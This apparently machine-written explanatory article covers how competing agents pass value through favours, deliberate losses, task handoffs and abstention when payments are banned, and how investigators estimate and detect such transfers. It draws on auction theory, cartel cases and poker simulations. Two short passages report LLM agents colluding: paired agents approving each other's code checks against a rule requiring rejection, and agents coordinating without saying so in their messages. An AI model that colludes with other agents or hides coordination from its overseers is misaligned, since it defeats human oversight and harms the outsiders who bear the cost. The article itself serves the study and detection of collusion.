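# Implicit value transfer between agents when explicit transfers are blocked

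## What an implicit transfer is and why banning payments does not stop it

An implicit transfer is an action that benefits someone else, leaves the actor worse off, and looks like ordinary play, work or trade. Examples include losing a game on purpose and staying out of an auction so that a rival can win at a low price. Many settings ban payments between competitors because a payment is the obvious way to reward a rival for not competing, but competitors can still reward each other through implicit transfers.

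*Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, by Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, gives an example in which two firms bid on two items, which could be contracts to cut timber on plots A and B. The lowest allowed bid is 1, and the price of each contract rises until only one firm is still bidding. Firm 1 values A at 96 and B at 72. Firm 2 values A at 6 and B at 54. The firms cannot pay each other. If they compete for both contracts, firm 2 drops out at 6 on A and at 54 on B, and firm 1 wins both. If each firm instead bids only on the contract it values most, firm 1 gets A for 1 and firm 2 gets B for 1.

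| | Each bids for itself | Each leaves one to the other | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit | 108 | 95 | −13 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0 | 53 | +53 |
| Seller's revenue | 60 | 2 | −58 |
| Total | 168 | 150 | −18 |

The seller bears most of the cost, but firm 1 also ends up 13 worse off than under competition, because it gave up a profit of 18 by leaving B alone and saved only 5 on A. It has two reasons to agree anyway. First, it cannot see its rival's values, and before the firms learn what the contracts are worth to them, both expect to earn more from splitting the contracts than from competing. Second, there may be another auction. Suppose the two firms swap values next time, so that firm 2 could have won both contracts. Over the two auctions, each firm then makes 148 instead of 108, and the seller collects 4 instead of 120.

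People do reach such arrangements. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk had students play auctions of this kind for up to 25 rounds, and the students could communicate only through their bids. Of the pairs new to the game, 3 of 30 kept the average price below half the competitive level, compared with 10 of 18 pairs who had played in an earlier session. No group of five kept it that low.

### The basic terms

Firm 1 did firm 2 a favour by not competing for B, and firm 2 returned the favour in the second auction. The definitions below cover "favour", "return" and other terms the subject needs.

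| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Any party that chooses actions and has its own stake in the result: a firm, a player, an algorithm or an AI system | A taxi driver deciding which fares to take |
| LLM agent | An AI system built on a large language model (a program trained on text) that takes actions over many steps | An assistant that searches for flights, compares them and books one |
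| Explicit transfer | A payment of money, tokens or credit that the books show as a payment | A bank transfer to a flatmate for half the rent |
| Side payment | An explicit transfer between colluding agents | A baker pays the baker across the road to keep prices high |
| Implicit transfer | An action that benefits another agent at a cost to the one who acts, and that looks like ordinary play, work or trade | A parent plays draughts badly so that the child wins |
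| Favour | A single implicit transfer | A waiter gives a colleague the table that tips well |
| Return favour | A later favour in the other direction that repays the first | The colleague gives up a good table the week after |
| Collusion | Coordination by some agents that benefits them at the expense of others and against the rules of the setting | Two card players agree never to bet against each other |
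| Tacit collusion | Collusion that agents sustain by watching and responding to each other, without an agreement | Two petrol stations match each other's price rises and never speak |
| Baseline | The estimate of what would have happened had each agent acted only for itself | How often the parent beats other adults at draughts |

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, define collusion as deliberate cooperation to the detriment of other parties, and note that some settings allow or even encourage it. The definition here therefore includes the words "against the rules of the setting", which exclude bridge partners and joint ventures. The paper also distinguishes collusion from cheating. Card players who show each other their hands are cheating, because the game contains no such move, whereas players can collude using only legal moves.

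The baseline is the harder idea to apply. Anyone can compute the size of firm 1's favour in the timber example because the example gives the values. In a real auction, nobody outside the firm sees the 96 and the 72, so an investigator has to estimate what honest bids would have been, and the estimated size of the favour depends on that guess.

### When favours can replace money

Favours can replace payments when the receiver gains more than the giver loses, the giver can expect something in return, and each side can see what the other did.

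Firm 1's favour cost it 18 and was worth 53 to firm 2, so both firms could gain by swapping such favours. If firm 2 had valued B at only 10, firm 1 would have given up a profit of 62 to hand over 9, and swapping favours like that would leave both firms poorer. Hopenhayn and Hauser (2004), in *Trading favors*, model this gap with players who each receive, at random moments, something that the partner values more. But the giver's cost is often hidden. In the experiment in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2024), a favour brings the recipient a fixed benefit and costs the provider either a little or a lot, and only the provider knows which. The favour is worth doing only when the cost is low, so a partner who declines may have a good reason or may be shirking.

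*Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) analyses a repeated game in which players cooperate only if both treat cooperation as a favour that the other must return, at once or later. The debt can shrink over quiet periods, and relationships that allow this do better than ones with a simple running debt.

A ban on payments seriously limits a cartel (a group of colluding firms) in a single auction for a single object, because the winner has no later auction in which to repay the others. Earlier theory, as Aoyagi (2003) recounts it, found that bidders could collude fully with side payments and only to a very limited extent without them. When auctions repeat, bidders can pass value to one another without exchanging money. In *Efficient collusion in repeated auctions with communication*, Aoyagi (2007) describes how they do this by taking turns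 to win, a practice known as bid rotation. Today's winner gives up a claim on the coming auctions, and the value of those auctions goes to the others. Firms can also transfer value through market share. In the most profitable schemes that Athey and Bagwell (1999) identify in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, a firm whose costs are high today gives up sales to a lower-cost rival and can expect a larger share later. These transfers work only if the firms care enough about later rounds.

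Colluders need to see what the other side did, and open procedures often let them. In the American school-milk auctions studied in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000), officials opened the sealed bids in public and announced every bidder's name and price, so a cartel could spot a defector the same day. Much less information can be enough. In Blume and Heidhues's (2008) model of repeated auctions, bidders see only who won and cannot identify a rival until its first win, yet sufficiently patient bidders still collude. Collusion becomes impossible only if their strategies do not depend on bidders' identities at all.

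### Four channels

An agent can lose on purpose so that a particular opponent wins, and the defeat looks ordinary in the record. Poker and sumo are the standard cases. The loser gives up prize money or rank, and the winner may make up for the loss in a later match.

In a task handoff, one agent gives another a job, customer or subcontract that it could have kept or given to somebody better. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, firms that agree to lose a tender often receive subcontracts from the winner in exchange. Sometimes the lowest bidder withdraws in favour of the next lowest, and the two split the higher price through a lucrative subcontract. The books record this money as payment for work. By contrast, a fake invoice for work that nobody did is a disguised side payment.

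Shared outputs offer a third route wherever agents review each other's work, since a reviewer can approve a partner's work without proper scrutiny. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had LLM agents work in pairs. Each agent checked a piece of code for bugs, and its partner then accepted or rejected that check. A rule allowed acceptance only on the basis of the partner's complete log, but the logs were far too long for the message channel, so the rule required a rejection every time. The pairs had come to accept anyway, and after a notice that rewards had stopped, they still accepted each other's work in 56 to 100 percent of episodes, depending on the model.

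That looks more like a habit than an exchange of favours. The reward favoured acceptance while it ran, so a lenient agent was not clearly giving anything up. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one member of the pair with a fresh agent that never accepted, the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, though it got nothing in return.

Abstention means not bidding, competing or undercutting where an agent acting for itself would have done so. Firm 1's choice not to bid on B is an example. In its guidelines on rigged public tenders, the OECD (2025) describes firms that agree not to bid, or that divide up customers and regions and stay out of each other's territory in return. Abstention may leave no trace. If too few bids would look odd, the abstaining firm can submit a cover bid, which is meant to lose and makes the auction look competitive.

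### Taking value from outsiders and sharing it out

Collusion takes value from outsiders such as customers, sellers or taxpayers, while an implicit transfer moves value between the colluders. The transfer determines who gains and who has a reason to keep colluding. The two are easy to confuse because a single act can do both.

The timber auction lets us separate them. If firm 2 stayed away from both contracts, firm 1 would buy each for 1 and make 166, which is 58 more than under competition, and all 58 would come from the seller. Firm 2 would get nothing and have no reason to stay away again. If the firms could make payments, firm 1 would give firm 2 part of the 58. Since they cannot, firm 1 leaves B to firm 2. This gives firm 2 a reason to keep colluding, but it wastes 18 because firm 2 values B less. The seller receives 2 in either case, so in this example the ban on payments costs the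 colluders 18 of their 58 and returns nothing to the seller.

Firms can also collude without transfers. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, study schemes that treat all firms alike and find that patient firms often do best by all charging one fixed price whatever their costs, so no firm owes another anything. Value transfers can also occur without collusion. For example, two waiters who swap tables transfer value but harm no one, as long as the restaurant does not mind.

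The school-milk cases show what firms do when payments are risky. Bidders in Florida and Texas had to sign a statement that they had no agreement with rivals and would neither give nor receive side payments. Dairies in both states rigged bids anyway, and all the accused firms later pleaded guilty. In Florida, an indictment described compensation for rigged bids, and the cartel members' market shares varied widely from year to year, as one would expect if members paid each other for lost contracts. Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of side payments in Texas. Members' shares there barely changed, and a firm that lost a school district to another member typically gained a different one the same year. In 1985, for instance, one firm gained four contracts and lost three, while another gained one and lost one.

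The steady shares fit a cartel that compensated its members with contracts, though a lack of evidence of payments does not prove that there were none. Pesendorfer plausibly suggests that colluders avoid side payments because they raise the risk of prosecution. If that is right, a well-enforced ban on payments will push some colluders towards favours.

### Why implicit transfers are hard to detect

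An outsider to the timber auction sees only that firm 1 bought A for 1 and firm 2 bought B for 1. The record would be identical if firm 1 had no use for B and firm 2 had no use for A. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk used laboratory experiments because low valuations and collusion can look the same in real auctions. Each action is also permitted on its own. No rule obliges a firm to bid or a player to win, so any offence lies in the combination of actions.

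Differences in skill also make collusion harder to detect. Mazrooei and colleagues simulated a population of card-playing programs, some colluding and some honest. On average, the skilled honest programs won money and the weaker pair of colluders lost money, though less than equally weak honest programs did. Accusing the biggest winners would have implicated some honest programs and missed that pair. The population also included programs that always played as if they were colluding with whoever sat beside them, which can look like collusion even when there is no agreement.

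Specialisation produces similar patterns. A dairy may win the same school district's contract every year because its plant is nearby. Pesendorfer checked this for Texas by counting bidders, and found an average of 5.8 per county, of whom about 4.1 won at least one contract there during the period. A lack of local competition is therefore unlikely to explain the steady shares. But Pesendorfer was working from guilty pleas, and an investigator who has only the bids has a weaker case.

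Friendship is ambiguous evidence of collusion. The OECD lists alumni associations and sports clubs among the networks where cartels can form, because familiarity builds trust. But people who know and trust each other also pass work to each other for innocent reasons.

LLM agents' messages may not show that they are coordinating, even if an operator stores every message. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes one environment where agents colluded without being instructed to. They put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

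## How much value agents can move without payments

Two agents will keep trading favours only while each gains more from the exchange than from accepting a favour and giving nothing back. Their gains then depend on how well they can get each item to whoever values it most, which is hard without money.

### How patient the agents must be

Suppose two agents take turns doing each other favours, one per round. Each favour lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b. If either agent ever refuses, the favours stop for good. The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the current one. With a δ of 0.9, a dollar next round counts as 90 cents now. The factor covers both impatience and the chance that the agents never meet again.

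An agent that keeps the promise pays c now, receives b next round, pays c in the round after, and so on:

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²)

An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good when δb ≥ c, which gives the threshold

δ ≥ c/b.

If a favour takes 2 from the giver and brings the receiver 10, the threshold is 0.2, so even very impatient agents can keep exchanging such favours. In the timber auction, splitting the contracts lowered firm 1's payoff by a net 13 and raised firm 2's by 53. If the firms swap values every time, the threshold is 13/53, or about 0.25.

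Agents need more patience when favours are less regular. If a coin toss decides each round who needs help, the giver may wait several rounds for repayment, and the threshold rises to 2c/(b + c), which is 1/3 in the same example. A known final round is a bigger obstacle, because nobody has a reason to give the last favour, so nobody has a reason to give the one before it, and so on back to the first.

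The formula also assumes that both agents know c and b. Bidders usually know only what an item is worth to themselves, and the lack of payments does the most harm in that case.

### What a ban on payments costs a bidding ring

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who collude. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares a strong ring, which can pay its members and keep newcomers out, with a weak ring, which cannot pay anyone. The strong ring in effect holds its own auction before the real one. In the version Pesendorfer describes, members bid for the right to be the ring's bidder in the real auction, and the losers share the highest of these bids.

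Suppose two bidders each value an item at between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the seller accepts any price. In the strong ring's private auction, each bidder does best to offer a third of its value. If the values are 0.9 and 0.6, the offers are 0.3 and 0.2. The bidder with the higher value pays the other 0.3, buys the item for almost nothing and keeps a gain of about 0.6. Exaggerating does not help, because a bidder who offers more pays more when it wins and sometimes wins when it would otherwise have lost and received compensation.

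A weak ring has nothing similar to discourage exaggerated claims. If it gave the item to whoever claimed the highest value, everyone would claim the maximum, 1. A member's chance of winning therefore cannot depend on the claims. McAfee and McMillan show that the ring can do no better than have its members submit identical bids and let the seller break the tie. Drawing lots or taking turns gives the same average profit.

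| | Average value to the winner | Average price | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rotation or identical bids | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Collusion with side payments | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Collusion raises the bidders' joint surplus by 1/3 with payments and by 1/6 without them. A ban on payments therefore halves the gain from colluding in this example, though the fraction depends on how the bidders' values are distributed. As in the timber auction, the seller gains nothing from the ban. The other 1/6 is wasted because, under rotation, the bidder who values the item less wins half the time.

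These figures assume that members stick to the scheme, which requires enough patience to resist the largest gain from cheating that can arise. That may be far more patience than the average favour requires. Under rotation, a bidder who stays out loses 1/6 on average and its partner gains 1/3, so the favour formula suggests a threshold of 1/2 for δ. However, bidders see their values before they decide, so a bidder who values the item at 1 could bid a cent on its partner's turn and take it. If the winner pays its own bid and cheating leads to permanent competition, strict turn-taking deters this only when δ is at least about 0.91. Identical bids need a δ of at least about 0.86, because a bidder with an even chance of winning gains at most 1/2 by cheating.

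### Future wins as currency

In a series of auctions, bidders can discourage exaggeration without using money, because a bidder who claims a high value today gives up some of its chance of winning later.

*Collusion in repeated auctions* (Vergote, 2011) describes a simple scheme of this kind for two bidders. In each auction, one of them is in favour. Both claim a value before the auction. With probability φ the higher claim wins, and otherwise the favoured bidder wins regardless of the claims. The claims also set the odds of being in favour in the next auction. In the example with uniformly distributed values, a bidder who claims x against a rival's y will be out of favour next time with probability (1 + x² − y²)/2, so claiming 0.8 against 0.4 gives a 74 percent chance of being out of favour. These odds are set so that the extra chance of winning today never justifies an inflated claim.

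The scheme works only if φ is below 1/3. When claims decide the winner more often, being in favour matters less, so the penalty for lying is weaker. As δ approaches 1, φ approaches 1/3, and the bidders recover a third of the gap between rotation and the full gain. In the uniform example, their joint surplus reaches 5/9 (about 0.556), compared with 0.5 under rotation and 0.667 with side payments. The share is one third for any distribution of values that meets a standard regularity condition. Vergote's condition for deterring open cheating gives a δ of roughly 0.9 here.

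Vergote refines a scheme from Aoyagi (2003), *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, in which the bidder with the higher reported value wins and the ring may then switch to a run of auctions that favour the other bidder. Aoyagi proves that this scheme beats any that ignores past reports, but does not establish by how much. Aoyagi's 2007 paper gets close to the full gain by assuming that values come from a finite list instead of a continuous range. With three or more bidders, recent winners sit out and the ring picks the highest-value bidder from the rest. With only two, whatever one bidder loses in later auctions the other must gain, so efficient collusion needs further conditions.

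Athey and Bagwell show a stronger result for firms whose costs take one of a few levels. When the discount factor is above a critical value strictly below 1, these firms earn as much as a perfectly coordinated cartel. They settle debts by shifting market share when their costs are equal, because total profit then doesn't depend on which firm makes the sale.

| Scheme | What the colluders achieve | Communication | What they must observe |
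|---|---|---|---|
| Vergote | A third of the gap between rotation and the full gain | Values announced before each auction | Claims and bids |
| Aoyagi (2003) | More than rotation | Reports to a go-between, who tells each bidder what to do | Who won |
| Aoyagi (2007) | Close to the full gain | As above, or public announcements | Who won |
| Athey and Bagwell | The full gain above a critical δ | Firms announce their costs | Every firm's price |

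Communication helps colluding bidders, but even without it they can do better than by taking turns to win. Aoyagi (2003) analyses a version in which bidders get their information from the winning bids. In these models, bidders who do not communicate cannot capture the whole surplus, although large rings can come close.

The one-third limit applies only to one deliberately simple scheme, so favours may recover more. The distinction between a finite list of values and a continuous range has no obvious counterpart in practice, so an investigator who wants a safe upper estimate should assume the full gain.

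The seller in all these models repeats the same auction, but a seller who reacts can do better. Larionov (2023) studies a patient seller who adjusts the reserve price, the lowest price it will accept, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller eventually takes back the colluders' entire surplus. Schemes that work against a passive seller therefore give upper estimates of what colluders can gain.

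### Auction experiments with talk, transfers and repetition

Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, tested a close version of the uniform example in a laboratory. In the main sessions, 388 people bid in pairs for an item worth between 0 and 100 cents to each of them, and the computer drew new pairs every round. Some could only bid, some could exchange messages first, and some could both exchange messages and send each other money after the auction, though nobody could commit to sending it. Half the conditions used first-price auctions, in which the winner pays their own bid, and half used second-price, in which the winner pays the other bid.

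In separate sessions, the same two people met every round, and neither could send money. After each round, the game had a 10 percent chance of ending. The table shows the seller's average revenue in cents and the share of auctions won by the bidder with the higher value.

| | Revenue, first-price | Revenue, second-price | Higher value won, first-price | Higher value won, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
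| New partners, no talk | 50.2 | 48.3 | 89% | 80% |
| New partners, talk | 36.5 | 28.3 | 84% | 78% |
| New partners, talk and transfers | 8.7 | 8.0 | 87% | 84% |
| Same partner, talk | 32.5 | 14.2 | 77% | 63% |

Talk alone had a limited effect. A bidder who agreed to lose got nothing for it, and most pairs did not discuss values or bids. Once bidders could send money, revenue fell by more than 80 percent, and the price was 2 cents or less in roughly three quarters of auctions.

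Standard theory predicts that transfers should make no difference here, since a winner who will probably never knowingly meet the same partner again has no reason to pay. Yet when the price was near zero, winners sent money in 85 percent of first-price auctions and 77 percent of second-price auctions, most often half of their profit. Agranov and Yariv point out that an even split also gives bidders a reason to report their values honestly, because both then want the item to go to whoever values it most. If winners kept 60 percent, a bidder would do better to claim one and a half times its true value. Estimates of what a ban on payments achieves therefore need to allow for some people honouring promises that nothing enforces.

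The repeated sessions come closer to an exchange of favours. In second-price auctions where bidders could talk, revenue was almost as low as with transfers, but the higher-value bidder won only 63 percent of the time instead of 84 percent. McAfee and McMillan's comparison predicts this kind of waste. The messages were mostly about taking turns, and the winner changed almost 6 times in ten rounds, compared with the 4.5 expected by chance.

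Bidders colluded less successfully in first-price auctions. When they could talk, 45 percent of repeated first-price auctions ended at the minimum price, compared with 69 percent of second-price ones. One likely reason is that in a second-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is to win can bid high without paying more, and a partner who cheats would have to pay that high bid to take the item. In a first-price auction, the bidder has to bid low to profit, so the partner can take the item by bidding slightly more. Without talk, repetition did not help first-price bidders, and the seller's revenue was 51.7.

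These comparisons are limited because each repeated condition had only 12 to 15 pairs. Agranov and Yariv also did not test fixed partners who could send money, so the table's last two rows differ both in whether partners were fixed and in whether they could send money. Participants did not risk prosecution for a transfer, which makes payments look more attractive than they are to a real cartel.

Rotation can also emerge without messages. Some of Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's student pairs bid for two items that were worth more together than apart, and these pairs often took turns buying both. In the timber example, suppose owning both plots adds 50 to their value. Firms that split the plots miss the extra 50 and get a total value of 150 per auction. If they take turns buying both, the total averages 164.

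### Two milk cartels, one with side payments

The convicted school-milk cartels in Florida and Texas offer a similar comparison outside the laboratory, because the Florida cartel appears to have used side payments and the Texas cartel does not appear to have. A trade journal reported allegations that the Florida members traded contracts in a statewide market.

A cartel that cannot pay its members has to keep each of them supplied with contracts, so Pesendorfer's model predicts that shares will vary less without payments. With ten firms, the variance in the number of contracts each firm wins should be at least 1.9 times as large when firms can pay. The data are consistent with this. Using a transformed measure of market share, Pesendorfer found a variance almost nine times as large in Florida, where the cartel used payments, as in Texas, where it did not. One Florida firm won 7 percent of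 contracts in 1984 and 39 percent in 1988.

Payments may not explain all of that difference. Florida's school boards merged many small contracts into larger ones over the decade, and shares vary more when there are fewer contracts. Pesendorfer repeated the analysis on a fixed set of districts and still found much more variation in Florida.

The cartels also treated existing customers differently. In Texas, the previous year's supplier kept 79 percent of contracts. In Florida the figure was 41 percent overall, with cartel firms keeping 35 percent of their contracts and outside firms keeping 70 percent. Florida's cartel seems to have moved contracts freely among its members and compensated them in cash.

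Pesendorfer's theory suggests that the lack of payments cost the Texas firms very little, because they had so many contracts to divide. In his ranking scheme, each firm lists all the contracts in order of preference. Each contract goes to the firm that ranked it highest, with ties settled by a coin toss. A firm cannot exaggerate its interest in every contract, because it can rank only one first. Contracts auctioned at about the same time can therefore serve the same purpose as future wins.

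For two firms with uniformly distributed costs and m contracts, the scheme yields a joint surplus of (4m − 1)/(6m) per contract. With one contract, the surplus is 1/2, the same as under rotation. Two contracts raise it to 0.583, which closes half the gap between rotation and the full surplus of 2/3, and ten raise it to 0.65, which closes nine tenths of the gap. With 136 contracts a year, the average in the Texas data, less than 1 percent of the gap remains.

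Real cartels will do worse than this because the calculation assumes a firm's costs for different contracts are independent. A dairy with an efficient plant may have lower costs on every contract. If a firm's cost were the same for every contract, its ranking would reveal nothing, and the ring could do no better than drawing lots. Also, no one outside the cartel knows what rules the Texas firms followed.

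Pesendorfer had no cost data, so he tested efficiency indirectly. A cartel that picks its lowest-cost member for each contract should tend to bid lower than an outside firm, even though it adds a larger margin. If it picks a member at random and all firms are alike, its bids should be similar to outsiders' bids. In both states, the cartel's lowest bids were significantly lower than outsiders' bids, after adjusting for the contract and the year. This is consistent with both cartels choosing low-cost members, with or without payments, but the test cannot rule out that cartel firms had lower costs to begin with.

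### Making an upper estimate

An investigator can estimate a rough upper limit on the value moved from four inputs. Suppose two suppliers meet in an auction every quarter. At the highest price the buyer will accept, each contract would earn either supplier a profit between $0 and $90,000, with every amount equally likely and a new amount drawn each time.

1. Count the repeat meetings, including separate contracts auctioned on the same day. If there is a 5 percent chance after each auction that the series ends, the suppliers can expect to meet about 20 times. Limits on repeat meetings can help by lowering this number.

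2. Estimate the spread of stakes. Here competition would earn the suppliers a joint $30,000 per contract on average, rotation $45,000 and perfect coordination $60,000. Over 20 auctions the most they can gain from colluding is $600,000. Vergote's scheme would bring at most $400,000, and plain rotation $300,000. The value passing between them is a separate figure: under rotation, each favour costs the giver $15,000 on average and brings the receiver $30,000, so 20 favours move $600,000 at a cost of $300,000. Check too whether the stakes change between meetings. Athey (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, shows that when each firm's costs never change, patient firms often do best to charge one price and share the market equally.

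3. Check patience against the largest temptation. If the suppliers count money next quarter at 98 percent of its value today, δ is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. That is just enough for strict rotation. If the auctions were annual and the suppliers counted next year's money at 90 percent, δ would be about 0.855, slightly too low even for identical bids at the best price. The ceiling should then come down, but not to zero, because Athey and colleagues find that impatient firms can sometimes sustain a less ambitious scheme with lower prices.

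4. Ask what the agents can see, and when. If three or more firms bid and the buyer announces the winning price but not the winner, the firms may be unable to tell who owes whom. Future wins then stop working as currency, and only schemes that treat every firm alike remain. Information that arrives before the auction can work against a ring. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a real ring that hid the chosen winner's bid from the members who had agreed to lose, so that they could not safely undercut it.

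## Measuring who gained from whose actions

An upper estimate gives the most value two agents could pass to each other. To learn how much they actually passed, an investigator has to trace each gain and loss back to the action that caused it, which takes four steps.

1. Fix the agents and the outcomes. The list should include everyone who can lose, such as the seller in an auction, and all outcomes need the same unit.

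2. Choose a baseline that covers how each agent would act in every position.

3. Value every agent's position before and after each action. The value is what the agent can expect to end up with if everyone follows the baseline from then on. A rule that gives such a value for every position is a value function.

4. Credit each change in value to whoever acted.

In the timber auction, the baseline is competition. The firms depart from it in two ways.

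| | Firm 1 leaves B alone | Firm 2 leaves A alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on firm 1 | −18 | +5 | −13 |
| Effect on firm 2 | +53 | 0 | +53 |
| Effect on the seller | −53 | −5 | −58 |

The totals match the earlier figures, but each now has an identified cause. Firm 1's decision accounts for 53 of the 58 that the seller lost. Only firm 1 made an implicit transfer, because firm 2 would have lost A anyway and so gave nothing up.

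### The collusion table

Mazrooei and colleagues developed this kind of accounting for card games and call the result a collusion table. Each row shows an agent whose prospects changed, and each column shows the agent whose actions changed them. The entry for row j and column k is

C(j, k) = Σ [V_j(after) − V_j(before)]

where V_j is the value of the position to agent j, and the sum runs over every action that k took. Chance has its own column, because a lucky card changes everyone's prospects without anybody choosing anything.

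Here is their example for a single game with three agents.

| | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| Effect on B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| Effect on C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published table has +2 for C's effect on A. That must be a misprint, since players can only win each other's money and every column has to sum to zero.)

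A and B each lowered their own prospects while raising the other's. Both lost the game, so a search for colluders among the winners would miss them and point to C. C won only because its cards added 45 to its result, while the players' actions subtracted 15 in total.

Mazrooei and colleagues turn the table into two scores for each pair. Total impact adds up everything the two agents did to themselves and to each other. For A and B, that is

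−3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12.

Marginal impact compares how each agent treated its partner with how it treated everyone else:

[C(B, A) − C(C, A)] + [C(A, B) − C(C, B)] = [8 − (−5)] + [13 − (−7)] = +33.

The other two pairs score below zero on both measures, with −10 and −14 for A and C, and −14 and −19 for B and C. With more than three agents, the investigator subtracts the average effect on all agents outside the pair.

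In a three-player game where the players' winnings sum to zero, marginal impact always equals total impact plus the two agents' effects on each other. For A and B, that is 12 + (8 + 13) = 33. This is because C loses whatever A's actions gain for A and B combined, and the same goes for B's actions.

### Why a deliberate loss can score zero

Suppose A deliberately loses an amount x to B, and nobody else gains or loses anything. A's effect on itself is −x, its effect on B is +x, and every other entry is 0. The scores are

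total impact = −x + x + 0 + 0 = 0

marginal impact = (x − 0) + (0 − 0) = x.

Total impact measures what the pair took from outsiders. This pair took nothing, so an investigator who computed only total impact would miss the loss, however large x was. Marginal impact captures the loss because A treated B better than it treated C.

Many favours have both a total and a marginal impact. For example, if A gives up 2, B gains 10 and C loses 8, the total impact is 8 and the marginal impact is 10 − (−8) = 18.

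Now suppose B returns the favour in the next game.

| | A's net gain | B's net gain | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1: A loses x to B | −x | +x | 0 | x |
| Game 2: B loses x to A | +x | −x | 0 | x |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | x |

The return favour cancels the first, so each agent's average winnings show only that it broke even. Marginal impact stays at x, but it would also be x if A had lost to B in both games. The full table distinguishes these cases because it shows whether the help went one way or both.

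Averages do not show the order of events. If each agent helps the other fifty times in a hundred games, the averages are the same whether the favours alternate or occur in random order, but only alternation suggests that one favour is given in return for another. An investigator should therefore keep the games in sequence and compare how often A helps B after receiving a favour with how often it does so otherwise.

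*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats a learning program as having a punishment strategy if its choices depend on whether a rival defected earlier. It measures this dependence with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The same measure can be applied to favours. If A helps B 70 percent of the time after B does A a favour and 20 percent of the time otherwise, the distance is 0.5. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from a simple learning program, but an outsider has to estimate them from the record of past actions, and a favour may be returned many rounds later.

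### A test with poker programs

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable collection of human games with known colluders, which is why they simulated a population of programs. It contained seven types of poker player, each in a skilled and a weak version:

- two colluders, which cooperated whenever they sat at the same table
- an ordinary honest player
- an honest player that defended itself when it met the colluding pair
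- a paranoid player that always defended itself
- two accidental colluders, one of which always favoured the player on its right and the other the player on its left.

The real colluders valued each chip their partner won at 0.9 of a chip of their own. The 14 programs formed 364 possible trios, and each trio played a million hands of a shortened version of Texas hold'em. The score for each of the 91 pairs is an average over the 12 trios that included both programs.

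*Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012) tried two value functions. One assumed that everyone would play the rest of the hand like the skilled honest program. The other assumed middling play, unlike any program in the population. The paper also ranked the pairs by money won and by their effects on each other alone. The table shows where the real colluders ranked among the 91 pairs.

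| Ranking | Value function | Hands per trio | Skilled colluders | Weak colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money won | None | 1,000,000 | 1st | 11th |
| Total impact | Skilled | 1,000,000 | 1st | 2nd |
| Total impact | Middling | 1,000,000 | 1st | 4th |
| Marginal impact | Skilled | 1,000,000 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Marginal impact | Middling | 1,000,000 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Effects on each other | Skilled | 1,000,000 | 9th | 17th |
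| Total impact | Middling | 100,000 | 1st | 4th |
| Marginal impact | Middling | 100,000 | 1st | 3rd |

With a million hands per trio, the top four pairs by total and marginal impact were always real or accidental colluders. This is a good result for a screen meant to show investigators where to look first, but it doesn't measure how often a high-ranking pair turns out to be innocent.

An innocent pair, made up of the skilled and weak programs that always favoured the player on their right, ranked first on marginal impact. Splitting the scores into their two parts shows how this pair differed from the skilled colluders. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet that opens each hand) per hand.

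| | Total impact | Effects on each other | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled colluders | 101 | 9 | 109 |
| Accidental colluders | 38 | 82 | 120 |

The real colluders made most of their joint gain at the third player's expense and hardly helped each other directly. The accidental pair, two programs with no agreement between them, passed 82 to each other and gave up about 45 of their own to do it. This is much closer to an exchange of favours than anything the real colluders did.

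This is partly because a colluder that values its partner's chips at 0.9 times its own has no reason to hand over chips one for one. So the experiment is good evidence that the scores can find pairs that exploit outsiders, but weak evidence about agents that lose on purpose.

An investigator could probably have shown that the accidental pair wasn't colluding by checking the seating. A program that helps whoever sits on its right should stop helping a particular opponent once that opponent moves to its left, while a real colluder should keep helping its partner wherever the partner sits.

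When pairs were ranked only by their effects on each other, the top seven all included the weak program that favoured its right-hand neighbour. That program played so badly that it benefited nearly everyone, which shows why marginal impact subtracts the help that outsiders receive.

### Choosing the baseline and the value function

The poker results depend on a reasonable estimate of what each position was worth. Mazrooei first tried a much simpler value function, which assumed that every player would call (match the current bet) for the rest of the hand. It did badly because when a sensible player folded a poor hand, the method credited the player with a large gain for avoiding the loss that the value function had assumed.

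In a match between three honest programs with identical strategies, the simple valuation gave each program an effect on its own winnings of between 332 and 572 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With a competent strategy as the baseline, no measured effect exceeded about 1.5. Errors as large as the simple valuation's can easily hide collusion. In a match between two colluders and an honest program, it gave the colluders a total impact of 401, but gave one colluder and the honest program 456, wrongly ranking them above the colluding pair. The same error occurred in a second match with a different honest program.

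One score did put the colluders first in both matches. It is the smaller of the two agents' contributions to their joint result, on the theory that real collusion needs both to take part. But in the second match the colluders ranked first by only 185 to 183, which is too close to rely on.

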